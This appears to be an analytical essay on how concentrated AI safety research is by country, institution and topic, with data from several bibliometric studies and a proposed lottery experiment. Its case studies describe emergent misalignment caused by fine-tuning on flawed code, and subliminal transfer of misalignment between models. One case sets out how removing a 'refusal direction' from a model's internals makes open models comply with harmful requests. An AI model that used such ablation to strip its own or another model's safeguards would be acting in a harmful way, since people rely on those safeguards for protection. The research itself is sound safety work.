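*Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, used a very broad definition of safety and found about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023. Of these, 30% had American authors, 18% European and 12% Chinese. Among the most-cited 10%, the American share was 44%. Nine of the ten most productive institutions were American, and the other was Tsinghua University in Beijing. The data exclude articles published only in Chinese, so they understate China's share.

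China has since moved ahead on at least one measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used keywords to count papers on "responsible AI", which includes fairness and privacy as well as safety, at six conferences. In 2025, China had 812 papers, the US 394, Singapore 112, the UK 103 and Hong Kong 98. In 2024, the US had 788 and China 322.

US output is unlikely to have halved in a year when the total grew by 19%, so a change in how authors' locations were recorded may explain part of the reversal. But even a large error would leave China a major contributor. No country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia made the top ten.

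China's growth is some evidence against the idea that restricted access drives people out of the field. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so researchers there have had less official access to the leading closed models than a student in the United States. Their output still grew, presumably with the help of Chinese models, many of which are open-weight. Access may still matter, since with more of it they might have published even more or studied different questions.

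### Many institutions, few questions

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and identified 2,182 on AI safety. Of these, 72% were on three topics: interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training (training it to behave as intended). Only 28 were on control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

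Safety papers also rely on a narrow range of evidence. Silva compared them with 4,226 papers on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. A paper can appear in more than one row.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| The model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
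| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The ethics column weakens the compliance hypothesis. Ethics researchers deal with the same university boards and AI companies as safety researchers, yet they study people nearly ten times as often. Training, interest and what reviewers expect must explain much of that gap. The safety column alone would be good evidence for the hypothesis, because the rarest kinds of research in it are often the ones that need permission.

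Silva's definitions probably exaggerate the contrast. Most research on harm to particular groups counts as ethics under them, and a study of how chatbots affect lonely people might appear in a psychology journal instead. The labels are also imperfect. When a second model disagreed with the first model's label, a human reviewer sided with the first 73% of the time.

Even so, the division between safety and ethics affects what safety researchers notice. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Other researchers have found that filters for toxic language, which are a safety measure, can harm speakers of African American English, but they framed and published this work as ethics.

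Safety and ethics researchers rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one group. Just 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two groups. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within a group rose to about 90%.

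The split may be less severe than this suggests, because Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, and half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. No data agreement or ethics board stops a safety researcher from writing a paper with an ethics researcher, so the range of ideas in a field can be narrow for reasons unrelated to compliance.

Independence from AI companies is a separate issue. Google DeepMind staff led 42 of the papers in the LessWrong count but appeared on 107, including many that other people led. Fellowships at AI companies can also lead to papers that company staff co-author but don't lead. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and doesn't require a PhD or previous publications, which probably brings in people whom a university would reject. But Anthropic's mentors propose the projects, and the research has to fit the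 company's priorities, so such a programme adds researchers to the field but doesn't necessarily add independent research questions.

### Is open-weight research any less concentrated?

Most experiments on open-weight models need no approval, so these models offer a rough test of whether compliance causes concentration. If approvals were the main cause, research on these models should be spread much more widely.

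*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examined papers that used eight families of open-weight models and found 242 that required access to the weights (the models' parameters). Universities contributed to 87% of these papers and companies to 50%, including 35% that involved both.

The work was highly concentrated by country. Authors at US organisations contributed to 65% of the papers and authors in China to 38%, with 12% involving both, so 91% had an author in at least one of the two countries. The UK and Canada came next, at 6% each.

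This comparison has major limitations. Miller and colleagues started with the most-cited papers that mentioned each family, which favours well-known institutions. Their sample ends in 2024, is mostly in English and isn't limited to safety. Comparing random samples of safety papers on open and closed models would be fairer. But the existing comparison is good evidence that removing the need for permission doesn't by itself spread research around the world, because researchers still need computers, training and a salary.

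The same study shows more clearly how access affects the questions people ask. Miller and colleagues also reviewed 137 papers that used closed models. In 129 of them, the researchers only sent prompts and studied the answers. In the other eight, which came from a separate search, they fine-tuned a model through OpenAI's interface. With open models, researchers could also examine and edit the model's internals, compress the model, or combine it with another.

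Closed interfaces can also change during a project. OpenAI halved the amount of data researchers could use for fine-tuning while Miller and colleagues were working.

### What small teams have found cheaply

Three of the best-known safety results of recent years needed little permission and not much computing.

**Emergent misalignment.** In February 2025, Betley and colleagues, from the nonprofit Truthful AI and several other institutions, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. *Nature* published the study in 2026.

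The team used a fine-tuning service open to any paying customer. OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens of training data, so one training run cost about $45 if each example had 300 tokens. The whole project cost far more because it took many runs and months of work. The open-weight models the team tested showed the effect much less often, so a group without access to GPT-4o might have missed it or thought it unimportant.

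OpenAI then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o, which no outsider could do. Turner and colleagues, in work from the mentoring programme MATS, reproduced the effect in open-weight models with as few as half a billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary gaming computer. The first experiment needed a closed model, but much of the later research didn't.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied why chatbots refuse harmful requests. They gave open-weight models harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the models' internal numbers for each kind, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference was a single pattern, or "direction", that largely controlled refusal. Removing it usually made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse even harmless ones. This worked in 13 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

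The work also began at MATS and needed no approval from the models' developers. The basic method uses only a few hundred prompts. If each chip costs $4 an hour, using four chips for an hour would cost $16.

In 2025, Anthropic fellows and their collaborators showed that one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning. A model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. Misalignment spread the same way, but only when both models shared a base model.

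Fellowships cost much more than these experiments. At the advertised rates for pay and computing, each four-month fellowship costs Anthropic about $127,000, not counting mentors' time. That is still only 7% of the $1.9 million spent on the trial with 153 novices.

These three cases show that small teams can do important work without much money, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens, because unsuccessful projects are much harder to find. Many of the people involved also had mentors or colleagues with experience. All three experiments were about the model itself and required no ethics board, users' conversations or laboratory, so cheap experiments have done little to fill the gaps in research on people.

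### Shared computers

Open-weight models are free to download, but the largest are expensive to run. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, so holding them requires at least eleven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting those chips at $4 an hour each would cost about $32,000 a month, even if a researcher used them for only a few minutes a day.

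The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), led by Northeastern University with $9 million from the US National Science Foundation, lets researchers share that cost. NDIF keeps a model running on its own computers. Researchers send it short programs specifying which of the model's internal numbers to record or change, and NDIF runs them and returns the results. If 100 teams shared the eleven chips, each would pay about $320 a month, just as sharing one compliance office is cheaper than running 100 separate ones.

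NDIF gives outsiders almost exactly the kind of access that interpretability researchers want to closed models, but it hosts open ones. An AI company could run a similar service for its own models without handing over the weights. It would have to limit what researchers could extract, since enough of a model's internal values might help someone copy it.

Public computing schemes support a wider range of projects. The US government's National AI Research Resource pilot, which began in 2024, gives US-based researchers free computing time, and its first call for projects focused on safe and trustworthy AI. The UK has also built public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, runs a cluster for safety researchers.

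Applying for computing time is also compliance overhead. Researchers have to describe their project, prove they are eligible and wait for a decision. A national scheme may also exclude people in other countries. NDIF requires less, but researchers initially had to apply to a pilot programme to use its 405-billion-parameter model. A public scheme that requires too much paperwork will mostly help universities that could have paid for the computing themselves.

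### What else could explain concentration?

**Computing requirements** explain why only a few institutions can train frontier models, but not why so few people study users. Most of the open-weight models in Miller and colleagues' sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so they could probably run on one or a few chips. A survey of 200 chatbot users needs even less computing. But easier approvals wouldn't give researchers the computing they need to study the largest models.

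Pay draws skilled people into companies. In 2025, AI companies commonly advertised research jobs at more than $300,000 a year, not counting shares, which was roughly five times what many US postdoctoral researchers earned. More than 35% of Anthropic's past fellows have joined the company full-time. Better access to closed models might persuade some people to stay outside companies, but the pay gap of more than $200,000 would remain.

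**Company secrecy** can hide concentration as well as cause it. If companies learn more but publish less, their share of papers can fall while their share of the knowledge grows. Strauss and colleagues found signs that the institutions they studied published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on an index of AI companies' transparency fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in 2025.

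**Funders' preferences** are harder to judge. According to the LessWrong post, 120 safety papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, while ten acknowledge the next philanthropic funder on the list, the Long-Term Future Fund. One foundation's preferences could therefore strongly affect which questions philanthropy pays for. But 120 is only about 5% of the papers, so most researchers must have had other support, such as university salaries and government grants.

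The field's beliefs matter too. Strauss and colleagues think the focus on models, rather than their users, comes partly from commercial incentives and partly from concern about human extinction. Silva traces it to the field's intellectual roots and a narrow idea of whose harm counts. Neither study tests its explanation, but either explanation could plausibly lead researchers to avoid a topic even when they could easily get approval.

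Comparing companies with universities helps test whether compliance is the cause, because companies already have the data and usually don't need an ethics board's approval. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, 0.6% of company papers dealt with medical settings, compared with 1.5% of university papers, and 0.5% dealt with misinformation, compared with 1.5%. Companies may have done more of this work privately, but in that case the obstacle is secrecy rather than compliance.

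### Which questions go unstudied, and where do people go?

In Strauss and colleagues' sample, about 22 papers dealt with behavioural topics such as persuasion and flattery, and none covered addiction or relationships with chatbots. Only four examined the moderation and filtering systems that companies put around their models. Researchers have published several studies of dependence and delusion since March 2025, but most relied on a company's help or a few volunteers.

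Access seems to matter most for questions about particular closed products. An outsider can test whether an open-weight model flatters people, but only OpenAI or a regulator could provide data on how often ChatGPT flattered its users last month, or whether a change to its filters helped.

No study has followed safety researchers who failed to get access, so nobody knows how many switched to open models and how many left the field. The best evidence on switching is indirect. Some researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed had dropped topics for lack of access but were still doing research. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI companies should have to release small open versions of their models, counts more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies that used versions of Meta's LLaMA.

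In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) tested whether LLaMA's release in February 2023 led to more research or just replaced older models. He compared the GitHub activity of about 6,400 researchers who worked on language models with that of about 4,800 programmers on unrelated projects. Over the following weeks, the researchers' activity rose by 40–140% relative to the programmers', depending on the method and period.

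In the main estimates, academics increased their activity more than industry researchers did, though the difference was within the margin of error. Contributions to public projects rose only among academics. That fits the idea that open models help people who don't have their own.

But LLaMA came out three months after ChatGPT and less than three weeks before GPT-4, so its effect is hard to isolate. Habibi still found an increase when he ended his analysis before GPT-4's release, but he had no data on who used LLaMA and warns against strong causal claims. He also followed only people who were already active, so the study can't show whether newcomers joined.

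Small teams that lose access probably switch to open-weight models more often than they leave the field, but switching has a drawback for the whole field. If hundreds of teams study the same few open-weight models, they may mistake a quirk of LLaMA for a general property of AI models. They also depend on a handful of companies to keep releasing models, even though they don't need those companies' permission for each experiment.

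### A study that could separate the causes

The clearest test would be a lottery. A funder could recruit 180 small teams and ask each to describe the study it would most like to run. It would then hold two separate draws:

| | No extra computing | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| **No compliance help** | 45 teams | 45 teams |
| **Compliance help** | 45 teams | 45 teams |

Compliance help would include an ethics board, a specialist to handle applications, and a host institution that could sign agreements. The computing should be worth as much as this help. After 18 months, the funder would check whether each team had run its preferred study, switched to an easier one, or given up.

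A trial with 90 teams given compliance help and 90 without it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 50% of the first group and 30% of the second ran their preferred study. If providing computing made just as much difference, compliance would not stand out as the cause. If neither helped, the obstacle would probably be access, skills or pay.

An AI company could add a third draw, for deeper access to a closed model, among teams that passed the same security check. This would separate the effect of application work from that of the company's freedom to refuse. It would also show what newcomers can do when access doesn't depend on connections.

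Recruitment would be critical because teams that apply for grants have already overcome some of the barriers. The funder should also invite graduates of training programmes and people who have stopped publishing. It should promise to support any competent proposal so that its own preferences don't decide the topics. The lottery still couldn't measure the effect of company salaries very well, though the funder could ask people who left why.

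A cheaper study could use a change in data access that will happen anyway. From January 2027, EU researchers can request data about ChatGPT, but not about companion apps that are too small for the law to cover. The study could compare how many teams publish on ChatGPT and on those apps before and after that date. Regulators have been slow, so an effect might take several years to appear.

Either study would need a measure of variety as well as a count of papers. Li, Dinh and colleagues (2024), in *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall*, used Shannon entropy to track the variety of authors' institutions before and after ChatGPT appeared. If pᵢ is institution i's share of the papers, then:

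H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Raising e to the power H gives an "effective number" of institutions. Four institutions with equal shares of the papers have an effective number of 4. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, the effective number is 2.6.

Applying the same formula to the 17 topics into which the LessWrong post sorted its 2,328 papers gives an effective number of about 8, because a few topics dominate. Researchers should calculate the effective numbers of institutions and topics separately, since a reform could easily double the number of institutions without adding a new question. They should also record who paid for each project and who could veto its publication, because neither number measures independence from AI companies.
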